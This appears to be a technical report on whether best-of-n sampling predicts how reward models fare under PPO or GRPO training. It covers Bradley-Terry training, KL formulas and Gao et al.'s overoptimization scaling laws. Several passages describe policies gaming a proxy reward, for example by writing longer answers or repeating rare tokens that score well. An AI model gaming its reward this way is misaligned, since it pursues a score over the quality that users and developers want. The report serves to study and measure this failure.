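# Best-of-n sampling as a test of how reward models hold up under reinforcement learning

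## Reward models, two ways of optimizing them, and the question

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. Developers use these scores as the target when they train a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In best-of-n sampling, the language model instead writes n answers to a prompt, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. If either method optimizes the score too far, the score tends to keep rising while the answers get worse. Best-of-n needs no training run, so researchers often try it first and treat the result as a hint of how the reward model would hold up in reinforcement learning.

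### How a reward model learns from pairs

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on chatbot answers. Someone asked whether the chatbot knew who the South African president was. The model Flan-T5-XXL replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 replied that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and suggested checking a recent source because political positions change. The person preferred GPT-4's answer, and that preference is all that matters in this record for training a reward model.

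Developers usually build the reward model from an existing language model. They take off the output layer, which predicts the next word, and attach a small layer that produces a single number, r. To connect that number to the recorded choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. For a prompt x and two answers, it gives the probability that a person prefers the first:

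$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability the formula assigns to the actual winner. If the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer one point below the Zuma answer, the loss on that pair is 1.31. If it scores the Ramaphosa answer one point above, the loss is 0.31. Gradient descent over many thousands of pairs raises the scores of winning answers and lowers the scores of losing ones.

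The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. The scores of two reward models therefore have no common zero, and comparing them requires aligning them first. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), the OpenAI experiment that most later work copies, shifted each reward model's scores so that the untrained policy averaged zero, and then rescaled them.

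The result is a proxy for what people want, and the South African example shows why. GPT-4's answer was more accurate, but it was also longer, more polite and more hedged, and a single comparison cannot show which of these differences decided the vote. More comparisons help only if these features vary separately across them. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model will keep rating longer answers higher, even at lengths where the extra words add nothing. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey, describes a stranger failure, in which a policy repeats rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model's training makes them score well.

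### Best-of-n, PPO and GRPO

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the base policy, which is the language model before optimization. The reward model scores each answer, and the procedure returns the one with the highest score. The number n sets the optimization pressure. At n = 1 the user gets an ordinary sample from the base policy, while at n = 1,000 the procedure selects strongly for a high reward-model score. The language model's weights don't change, so even at large n the base policy generates the returned answer unaided.

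Proximal policy optimization (PPO) repeatedly updates the policy's weights. In each round, the current policy generates answers to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. A second network, the value function, predicts the expected score at each token, and the token's advantage is the outcome minus that prediction. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. PPO limits the size of each step using the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. Once the ratio has moved past a set limit in the desired direction (say, 1.2 for a token with a positive advantage), the objective goes flat and no longer pushes the probability further. The updated policy then generates the next batch, so many small steps can add up to a large change from the base policy.

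Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced by DeepSeek, keeps PPO's clipped steps but drops the value function. The policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 7, 1, 1 and −1, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 3, so the advantages are 1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1. The update makes the first answer more likely and the other three less likely. Best-of-4 would return the answer that scored 7 and leave the policy unchanged.

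To say how far any of these methods has moved the policy, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an optimized policy π and a base policy π₀ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the optimized policy, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. It is measured in nats. If the optimized policy gives only answers from the better-scoring half of what the base policy would write, in the same proportions as before, each of those answers is twice as likely and the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. If it gives only answers from the top thousandth, the divergence is about 6.9 nats. The divergence grows fast when the optimized policy favours answers that the base policy hardly ever gave, and much less when it only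 drops some of the old ones. For best-of-n, the divergence can be calculated directly from a formula in n, but for reinforcement learning researchers have to estimate it from samples.

The KL penalty turns this measure into a brake. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) writes the reward that PPO works with as

$$R^{\mathrm{PPO}}(x,y) = R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

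With β at 0.1, an answer that has become 150 times more likely loses half a point, which a higher score from the reward model has to offset. GRPO implementations usually put the penalty into the loss as a separate term, for the same purpose. Researchers disagree about how much protection it gives. Gao and colleagues found that in their set-up the penalty helped no more than stopping early would have. The policy's true quality depended on how far it had moved, whatever the penalty, and they switched the penalty off for their other experiments. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warned that their finding might be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, so it is weak evidence against the penalty in general.

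### Overoptimization, and a stand-in for people

Overoptimization is the stage at which the reward model's score still rises while true quality falls. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. To detect it, researchers must measure true quality at many points during optimization. Asking people each time is expensive, especially because the differences are small and take many labels to detect.

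Gao and colleagues avoided this by replacing human judges with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters. They called it the gold reward model and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the answer it scored higher. The team trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy, by best-of-n or by PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, and the shape of the curve differed between the two methods.

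This setup makes the gold reward easy to look up, and most experiments on this subject use some version of it. Its weakness is that it shows how a proxy fails to copy the gold model, but not how the gold model fails to match human judgment. In mathematics, researchers have a better option because they can check whether the final answer is correct and use that as the gold reward.

A proxy can also disappoint without any overoptimization. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Then a rise of one unit in the proxy brings, on average, a rise in the gold reward of

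$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

With equal variances, that is half a unit. The other half of the proxy's gain is noise, so the gold reward falls further behind the proxy but never goes down. Gao and colleagues did see it go down, so something other than this kind of noise must have been involved. They attribute the decline mostly to answers unlike anything in the proxy's training data.

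### The forecast, and why people want it

This report examines the forecast that reward models which do badly under best-of-n will also do badly under reinforcement learning. Both methods raise the same proxy reward, and Gao and colleagues found that PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward than when they plotted it against KL divergence. The forecast could still fail because best-of-n only selects among samples from the base policy, while PPO repeatedly updates the policy and samples from the new version. A reward model may be reliable on the base policy's outputs but unreliable on the outputs PPO reaches.

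According to Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, the gold-standard way to judge a reward model is to do a full RLHF run and test the resulting model, but this is prohibitively expensive. A developer with ten candidate reward models would need ten such runs. With best-of-n, the developer could use one pool of sampled answers to forecast the results for all ten.

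Even a finished reinforcement learning run is ambiguous evidence about the reward model. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, point out that the result also depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm, the computing budget and the hyperparameters, which researchers tend to choose ad hoc. It depends on the policy too. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found that results can drop sharply when the reward model and the policy come from different model lineages, so the best reward model for one team may be a poor choice for another. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) justifies using best-of-n instead of PPO on the grounds that it separates the quality of the reward model from the behaviour of the optimizer. This separation helps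 researchers study reward models, but it is a drawback for forecasting the results of reinforcement learning, which depend partly on the optimizer's behaviour.

A test that takes even less compute is to count how often the reward model picks the better answer from a fixed set of pairs, but this accuracy has been a poor guide to training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between it and the quality of the policy, with equally accurate reward models producing different policies. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), an account of training reasoning models, likewise found that a higher score on the benchmark RewardBench did not necessarily bring a better policy, and that a reward model's vulnerability to exploitation mattered more. In its runs, a policy trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to gain score by writing longer answers, while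 length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. Weaknesses of this kind show up when answers are optimized against the reward model, which a test on fixed pairs does not do.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, instead use a few hundred items, each rated by several people, to calculate how much a small amount of optimization should improve human-rated quality. Their method applies only up to a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, so it does not cover the range where overoptimization usually begins. When they trained a real policy, the gain was about half what the idealized calculation gives for the same KL divergence.

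Best-of-n applies much more pressure than that, and many researchers treat it as informative about training. *APLOT* (2025), which proposes a new way to train reward models, is typical. Its gold score rose steadily as n grew, which the paper takes as a sign of robustness for RLHF, and a later PPO experiment in the paper also favoured the method. But in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three of the reward models compared performed similarly under best-of-n, and two of those three degraded quickly under PPO. Best-of-n results can therefore fail to predict how a reward model will perform in training, and how often they fail depends partly on which outcome is being predicted.

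### Three things to forecast

A reward model can do badly under reinforcement learning in several senses. The proxy–gold gap may be wide at the end of training, meaning that the gold reward is well below what the proxy reward predicts once both are on a common scale. The gold reward may fall far below its peak. Or the final policy may be poor, as measured by the gold reward or a benchmark, regardless of how the proxy reward changed during training.

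The more exploitable of two reward models can easily produce the better policy. Suppose the base policy scores 0 on a scale shared by the proxy and gold rewards. Training against reward model A raises the proxy reward to 2.0, while the gold reward rises to 1.0 and then falls to 0.9. Training against B raises the proxy reward to 0.8 and the gold reward to 0.7, and both stay there. A is more exploitable because it has the wider final gap between proxy and gold (1.1 against 0.1) and the only fall in gold reward, but its policy still ends with a higher gold reward than B's (0.9 against 0.7).

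*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a real case from creative writing. The reward models are language models that read two stories and name the better one, and the gold judge is a larger model of the same kind. The team trained policies by online direct preference optimization, a relative of PPO that learns from fresh pairs ranked by the reward model. A reward model that the team had trained to reason before its verdict took its policy to a peak gold rating of 803 Elo points (the scale used in chess), but by step 460 the policy had fallen to 501. The off-the-shelf version of the same reward model never got its policy to 803, but that policy stood at 542 at step 460. The trained reward model was therefore better by peak rating but worse by the size of the fall and by the rating at step 460.

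Which of these matters depends on the user. A developer who can measure true quality during training will stop at the peak and care little about the fall after it. A developer who can't measure it cannot tell from the proxy when to stop, so the fall is the main danger. Someone choosing between reward models for a product mostly wants the best final policy. Studies also differ in what they measure. Gao and colleagues track the gap and the peak, while Malik and colleagues compare final quality. Kim and colleagues measure a version of the gap under best-of-n and final quality under both methods. They found that the benchmark designs that track the gap most closely are not the ones that best predict how good the policy will be.

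## How the best-of-n test is run

A best-of-n test produces two curves for each reward model. One gives the average proxy reward of the answers that the reward model selects, the other gives the average gold reward of the same answers, and both run from n = 1 upwards. Overoptimization begins at the peak of the gold curve. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts, usually several hundred.
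2. Sample N answers to each prompt from the base policy, and store them.
3. Score every stored answer with each reward model under test and with the gold measure.
4. For each reward model and each n up to N, calculate the average proxy and gold rewards of the winning answer, and plot both against n.

The reward models don't affect the sampling, so they can all score the same answers. Malik and colleagues ran 113 reward models over one pool of 16 answers per prompt. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) did the same with 20. Sharing the pool makes the comparison fairer, because if the base policy writes unusually good answers to some prompt, every reward model can choose from them.

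On a single prompt, the gold score changes erratically as n grows. Gao and colleagues list the winners for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 the winner was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. By n = 100 the winner was a sentence about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it was a definition of a pothole, which scored 0.55, higher than the sponge, so the gold model was evidently wrong about this riddle too. Averaging over many prompts largely cancels these jumps, so the number of prompts matters as well as the number of answers. With 500 prompts and answer correctness as the gold measure, an accuracy near 50% at n = N has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a one-point lead for one reward model over another may be luck.

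### Every n from one pool of answers

Gao and colleagues estimate the gold reward at a given n by averaging over every possible group of n answers in the stored pool, taking from each group the gold reward of the answer with the highest proxy reward. The method comes from an appendix to *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's paper on a language model that answers questions by browsing the web. It is less wasteful than repeatedly drawing n new answers, picking the one with the highest proxy reward, and averaging the gold rewards. At n = 64, each repetition of that simpler method uses 64 answers to get one number, and none of them count towards the estimate for any other n.

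A pool of 1,024 answers contains more than 10¹⁰⁰ different groups of 64, but nobody has to list them. Sort the answers by rising proxy reward, and let gᵢ be the gold reward of the i-th. That answer wins a group only if the group contains it and the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it. The number of such groups is C(i−1, n−1), out of C(N, n) groups in total, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The estimate for one prompt is therefore

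$$\hat{G}_n = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\; g_i$$

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it averages to the true value over many pools. Applying the same weights to the proxy rewards gives the proxy curve.

Suppose the pool holds four answers with gold rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, listed from lowest to highest proxy reward. The reward model has ordered the first three correctly but ranked the worst answer highest.

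| n | Weight on 0.2 | Weight on 0.5 | Weight on 0.9 | Weight on 0.1 | Estimated gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.425 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 0.433 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.300 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |

The gold reward rises slightly from n = 1 to n = 2, because dropping the 0.2 answer raises it slightly more than the extra weight on the 0.1 answer lowers it, and then falls as n increases further. The top answer's weight is always n/N, so if that answer is badly overrated, it does little harm at small n but alone determines the gold reward at n = N.

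The curve is also noisiest at its right-hand end, because at n = N a single answer per prompt receives all the weight. Drawing more answers than the largest n of interest helps reduce this noise.

### Converting n into KL divergence

PPO has no n, so a plot that shows both methods needs an axis other than n, usually the KL divergence from the base policy. A short calculation gives this divergence for best-of-n.

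Let u be an answer's quantile, meaning the share of the base policy's answers that score below it. For ordinary samples from the base policy, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The winner of n draws has a quantile below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile, n·uⁿ⁻¹. Because the base density is 1 everywhere, n·uⁿ⁻¹ is also how many times likelier best-of-n makes an answer at quantile u. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the winners. The logarithm equals log n + (n − 1) log u, so only the average of log u is still needed. For a winner, −log u exceeds any positive number t with probability e^(−nt), which is an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/n. The average of log u is therefore −1/n, which gives

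$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Always choosing an answer from the top 1/n would give log n, but best-of-n sometimes returns a lower-ranked answer, which reduces the value by about one nat for large n.

| n | KL divergence by the formula | Where it has served |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 nats | The pool of Malik and colleagues |
| 64 | 3.2 nats | The largest n in *WebGPT* |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | The main runs of Gao and colleagues |
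| 60,000 | 10.0 nats | A later, longer run by Gao and colleagues |

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI paper on RLHF, used the formula to describe its best-of-n policies, and later papers treated it as exact. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* mentions in passing that the formula requires a distribution without point masses, meaning that no single answer has a probability above zero. A language model that writes answers of limited length never meets this condition. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound when the condition fails.

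For example, an answer that the base policy gives 20% of the time occupies a fifth of the quantile scale. In the derivation, the top of that stretch becomes likelier than the bottom, and this difference adds to the divergence even though both ends are the same answer. The extreme case in the paper is a policy with two equally likely answers, one scoring 1 and the other 0. At most, best-of-n returns the better answer every time, doubling its probability, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.2 nats at n = 64 and grows without limit as n increases.

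The error depends on how probable individual answers are. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. At n = 1,000, with no answer more likely than one in a billion, that is less than 0.002 nats. The formula is therefore accurate for long free-form answers, because a policy can word them in so many ways that each wording is improbable. It is inaccurate when n times the highest-scoring answer's probability is large. If that answer has a base probability of 1%, the true divergence levels off at log 100, or 4.6 nats, while the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000. When Beirami and colleagues tested the language model Gemma 9B on prompts like "What is the capital of France?", the formula noticeably overstated the divergence even at n around 20.

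They propose a replacement that needs one more number, the probability ε that the base policy gives to the winning answer:

$$d_n(\varepsilon) = (1-\varepsilon)^n\left(\log n + (n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon) - \tfrac{n-1}{n}\right) + \left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\right)\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}$$

When nε is tiny, the second term vanishes, leaving the old formula. When nε is large, the first term vanishes and log(1/ε) remains. In their numerical examples, the average of this estimate stayed close to the true divergence. They conjecture that the average is never below the true divergence. Tens of thousands of random trials support this, but no one has yet proved it.

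The correction matters for plots that put best-of-n and PPO on a common KL axis. The old formula overstates the KL of best-of-n, so best-of-n moves the policy less for a given reward than these plots show. The correction doesn't affect comparisons between reward models at equal n, which don't need a KL figure.

### What the test costs

With 500 prompts and n = 1,024, the size that Kim and colleagues used for mathematics, the base policy generates 512,000 answers and the gold measure scores them. Both steps are done only once, so each reward model tested adds only its own 512,000 scores. Scoring takes less compute than generating, because a policy needs one pass through its network for every token, whereas a typical reward model scores a finished answer in a single pass.

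*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reports that sampling 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and scoring them with a proxy and a gold model, took about 700 hours on A100 GPUs. That is about a fifth of a second of GPU time per answer, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and answers of at most 256 tokens. At the same rate, 512,000 answers would take about 29 GPU-hours. Larger policies and longer answers would take longer.

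PPO runs can't share answers this way, because what a policy writes during training depends on the reward model that scores it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, each of the two main runs took a million episodes, with a new summary in every episode and four training passes over each batch of summaries. A single reward model may also need more than one run. Malik and colleagues tried several hyperparameter settings and reported the best checkpoint they found. They tested 113 reward models with best-of-n but only 17 with PPO. They also restricted PPO to reward models that split text into the same tokens as the policy, because mixing tokenizers is complicated to implement. Best-of-n doesn't need this restriction, since the reward model only scores finished text.

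For a single reward model, though, best-of-n doesn't necessarily take less compute than PPO. The 700-hour test needed 12.5 million answers, over ten times as many as one of those million-episode PPO runs, although the models differ, so this compares the number of answers and not GPU time. Best-of-n saves compute by reusing the pool for many reward models and by keeping n moderate.

Keeping n moderate limits how much optimization the test can apply. Solving the formula for n gives n ≈ e^(KL+1), so each additional nat multiplies the number of samples needed by about 2.7. The final PPO policies in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* were 14 and 18 nats from their starting points, and an earlier policy was 19 nats away. Best-of-n would need about 3 million answers per prompt to reach 14 nats, nearly 500 million to reach 19, and about 3 × 10¹³ to reach 30. Generating that last number at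 a fifth of a second per answer would take one GPU about 190,000 years for a single prompt. The exact divergence at any n is equal to or lower than the formula's value, so best-of-n could need even more samples than these estimates.

OpenAI describes best-of-n as suitable only for a small amount of optimization. It reports that in its settings, such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. A best-of-n test with n = 16 or 64 reaches a much smaller divergence. However, PPO and best-of-n gain different amounts of reward per nat, so equal KL divergence does not mean equal optimization pressure on the reward model.

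### Choices that change the result

The choice of gold measure matters most. *WebGPT* used a validation reward model, trained on a separate part of the same human comparisons. Its scores predicted people's preferences well up to n = 64, but the paper cautions that they would probably be too high at much larger n, because the validation model would eventually be overoptimized too. Two reward models trained on similar data are likely to share some mistakes. An answer that wins because of a shared mistake gets a high score from both, so the gold curve keeps rising when it should fall. Gao and colleagues caution that their own results with a gold model may not carry over to human judges, because reward models correlate substantially with one another. Checking the final answer in mathematics avoids this problem, but a faulty argument that ends in the right number still counts as correct. Kim and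 colleagues calculated their results with both a strong reward model and correctness as the gold measure.

Rescaling the proxy's scores doesn't change which answer wins, because best-of-n uses only their order within each prompt. Adding a constant, doubling every score or compressing them all into the range from 0 to 1 leaves the gold curve unchanged, but it changes the proxy curve and therefore the proxy–gold gap. For this reason, Gao and colleagues gave the gold scores unit variance and scaled each proxy's scores so that its implied preference probabilities matched the gold model's as closely as possible on a validation set. A study that skips this step can still show where the gold reward peaks, but its gaps are in arbitrary units.

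Counting how often the best-of-n answer outscores a fresh answer from the base policy avoids the need for units, but only the gold win rate can distinguish a good reward model from a useless one. Beirami and colleagues show that the proxy win rate is at most n/(n + 1), and that it comes very close to this limit when individual answers are improbable. Among n + 1 answers drawn in the same way, the fresh one has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being the best. At n = 16 the proxy win rate is therefore about 94% for both good and useless reward models, provided there are no ties.

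Malik and colleagues found that language models used as reward models to give marks out of ten often give several answers the same mark. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) sensibly has best-of-n choose at random among tied answers. Giving each tied answer the average gold reward of its group has the same effect in the estimator. If the top two answers in the four-answer example had tied, the estimate at n = 4 would be 0.5, whereas an arbitrary sort order would give either 0.9 or 0.1. Ties also weaken the optimization. If a reward model gives every answer the same mark, best-of-n returns an ordinary sample, and the KL divergence is zero at every n.

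Sampling settings determine which answers enter the pool. At temperature 1 the policy samples from its own probabilities, and at lower temperatures it favours the more likely tokens more strongly. At each step, top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up a set share of the probability, such as 90% for a top-p of 0.9. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* sampled its best-of-n answers at temperature 0.7. Kim and colleagues used temperature 1 and a top-p of 0.95 in their tests with 64 answers. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* generally used a top-p of 0.9 but used 1.0 in PPO training, so PPO could try unlikely tokens that the best-of-n pool left out. If the reward model overrates answers containing such tokens, best-of-n cannot find them. The KL figure also changes, because it then measures the distance from the restricted sampling distribution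 rather than from the base policy.

Finally, the base policy has to write answers of varying quality. Malik and colleagues first tried strong instruction-tuned models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but so many of the 16 answers were correct that choosing among them revealed little. If a policy answers a question correctly 95% of the time, all 16 answers are correct in 44% of pools, and every reward model gets a perfect score on those pools. They settled on a weaker model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. This gives a clearer signal, but a developer who intends to train a stronger policy then learns how the reward model handles the weaker policy's mistakes instead of the stronger one's. Harder prompts would restore the variation while keeping the stronger policy.

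## The 2022 OpenAI experiment and its two scaling laws

In 2022, Gao and colleagues optimized against the same reward models with both best-of-n and PPO. Their experiment therefore directly tests whether best-of-n predicts how a reward model holds up under reinforcement learning, at least for one family of reward models. For each method, they found a short formula for how the gold reward rises and then falls.

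### The policy and the reward models

The set-up came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. All the policies and reward models started as GPT-3 models, and the policies then learned from answers written by people. The policy in the main runs had 1.2 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, and the team trained each proxy on 90,000 of them and used the other 10,000 to measure the proxy's loss. They left out two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which did little better than chance and did not fit the trend.

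All the proxies in the main runs learned from the same pairs, so they differed only in size. Other runs varied the number of pairs or used a 6-billion-parameter policy. PPO ran without a KL penalty. In a separate test, the penalty had only widened the gap between proxy and gold scores at a given KL divergence.

### A formula for each method

Both formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence. The KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change: shifting a normal distribution by 0.2 standard deviations gives 0.02 nats, and shifting it twice as far gives 0.08. Taking the square root means that d doubles when the shift doubles. On a scale where the base policy has a gold reward of 0, the formulas are

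$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Each combination of method and reward model has its own α and β, which the team estimated from the measured curve. A high α means a fast early gain, and a high β means the curve soon bends down. Gao and colleagues suggest that ordinary noise in the proxy lowers α, while β comes mostly from answers unlike the proxy's training data.

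The gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so

$$d_{\mathrm{peak}} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\mathrm{peak}} = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so

$$d_{\mathrm{peak}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\mathrm{peak}} = \beta\, d_{\mathrm{peak}}$$

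The height is βd because log d equals α/β − 1 at the peak, which leaves exactly β inside the bracket of the formula.

If a reward model has α = 1.0 and β = 0.30 under best-of-n (invented values, like the others in this section's worked examples), the gold reward peaks at 0.83 when d = 1.67, which is 2.8 nats or n of about 43. It returns to the base policy's level at d = 3.33, or 11 nats. For reinforcement learning with α = 0.6 and β = 0.25, the gold reward peaks at 0.25 × 4.06 = 1.01 when d = e^1.4 = 4.06, or 16 nats. It returns to the base level at d = e^2.4 = 11.0, or 122 nats. In general, best-of-n loses its whole gain at four times the KL divergence of the peak, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times.

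The team chose these formulas by trial and error on the curves from the experiment, so a good fit to those curves is weak evidence. They also tested the best-of-n formula on new data. They had seen results only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, when they settled on the formula. They then sampled up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and report that it extrapolated accurately. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the formula to the early part of each run and extended it to the rest, but they had already seen the later parts when they chose the formula.

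They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward under either method. It grows roughly in proportion to d, but a straight line extrapolates badly. Anyone predicting the gap between proxy and gold reward therefore has a formula only for the gold reward.

The reinforcement learning formula also fails near zero. As d approaches zero, log d falls without limit and the slope becomes infinite, but no real policy improves infinitely fast at the start. The team tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which gives a finite slope at zero but extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried d(α − βd^γ), which has a third coefficient, and the best fits had a small γ. This formula is the same as the best-of-n formula when γ = 1, and it approaches the logarithmic one as γ approaches zero if the other coefficients are adjusted to match.

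The failure near zero matters little in practice. If gold scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, no policy can gain more than about 1.41d. The example with α = 0.6 and β = 0.25 exceeds this limit only when the KL divergence is below 0.0015 nats.

### Why equal KL divergence is not equal pressure

Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach the peak and to fall from it. Lambert describes the same pattern for PPO in general. Under best-of-n, the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Each PPO step starts from the policy the previous step produced, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

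Much of that movement need not affect the reward. Suppose an answer has 100 places where the base policy is equally likely to use either of two synonyms. If training happens to make the policy always use the same one, the divergence rises by 100 × log 2, or 69 nats, but the answer is no better or worse. Best-of-n doesn't drift in this way, since it selects answers only by their proxy reward. Conversely, Gao and colleagues point out that a very small but well-aimed change to a policy could alter its behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence. They conclude that KL divergence is a good measure of optimization within one method but shouldn't be used to compare methods.

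The proxy reward is a better common axis because both methods optimize it. Using it brought the team's curves for the two methods much closer together, though two differences remained. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, so it needed more proxy reward to reach the same gold reward. Later, it peaked at a higher gold reward than best-of-n. A developer who used the best-of-n curve to estimate a PPO run's gold reward from its proxy reward would therefore overestimate it early in training and underestimate its peak.

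The proxy axis can also be used to choose n, by finding the n whose average proxy reward equals what the training run is expected to reach. If the base policy's proxy scores follow a normal distribution, a gain of three standard deviations requires an n between 400 and 500. A gain of five requires about two million, so long training runs remain hard to imitate even when matching on proxy reward.

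Two policies with equal proxy reward can differ in quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tested a variant of PPO that holds the proxy reward near a chosen threshold. The proxy reward stayed there, but the gold reward kept changing.

### Does the order carry over?

Under both methods, β fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the reward model grew. For best-of-n, α also changed smoothly with size. For reinforcement learning, a single α for all the reward models fit the curves well.

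Because α is shared, every reinforcement learning curve has the same gold reward, α, at 1 nat, where log d is zero. Beyond 1 nat, the reward model with the smaller β always has the higher gold reward, and its peak is also higher. The order of the reward models under PPO is therefore the same wherever training stops past 1 nat. Larger reward models also did better under best-of-n, so within this family the order is broadly the same for both methods.

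This is weak support for the forecast, because the reward models differed only in size and anyone could have predicted the same order from their parameter counts. A developer's candidates usually also differ in training data and method, and the experiment doesn't show whether best-of-n would rank those correctly.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" gives no rule for converting one method's coefficients into the other's. A developer who has measured α and β under best-of-n still doesn't know when the gold reward will peak under PPO. Running PPO at a few reward model sizes would reveal the trend in β, but the developer could then forecast β from size without using best-of-n.

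Even a fairly good conversion rule might not be enough, because the peak under reinforcement learning depends exponentially on α/β. A small error in the estimate of β could therefore cause a large error in the predicted stopping point. In the example above, lowering β by a fifth, from 0.25 to 0.20, moves the peak from 16 nats to 55 and raises its height from 1.01 to 1.48. Under best-of-n, the same proportional reduction, from 0.30 to 0.24, moves the peak only from 2.8 nats to 4.3.

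In the runs that varied the amount of data, more pairs led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimization under both methods, but the trends in α and β were less clean. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, reward models of every size stayed close to chance. Training a reward model on the same pairs again didn't help. Four passes over 2,000 pairs gave a validation loss of 0.684, against 0.693 for pure guessing, while one pass over 8,000 pairs gave 0.655. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the peak gold reward under best-of-n grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs.

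Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust, whatever their combination of size and data. They found weak evidence for this in the gold rewards at n = 1,000. If this were true in general, a best-of-n test would add nothing to the loss on fixed pairs. But these reward models shared an architecture and a gold model, and results from more varied reward models suggest otherwise.

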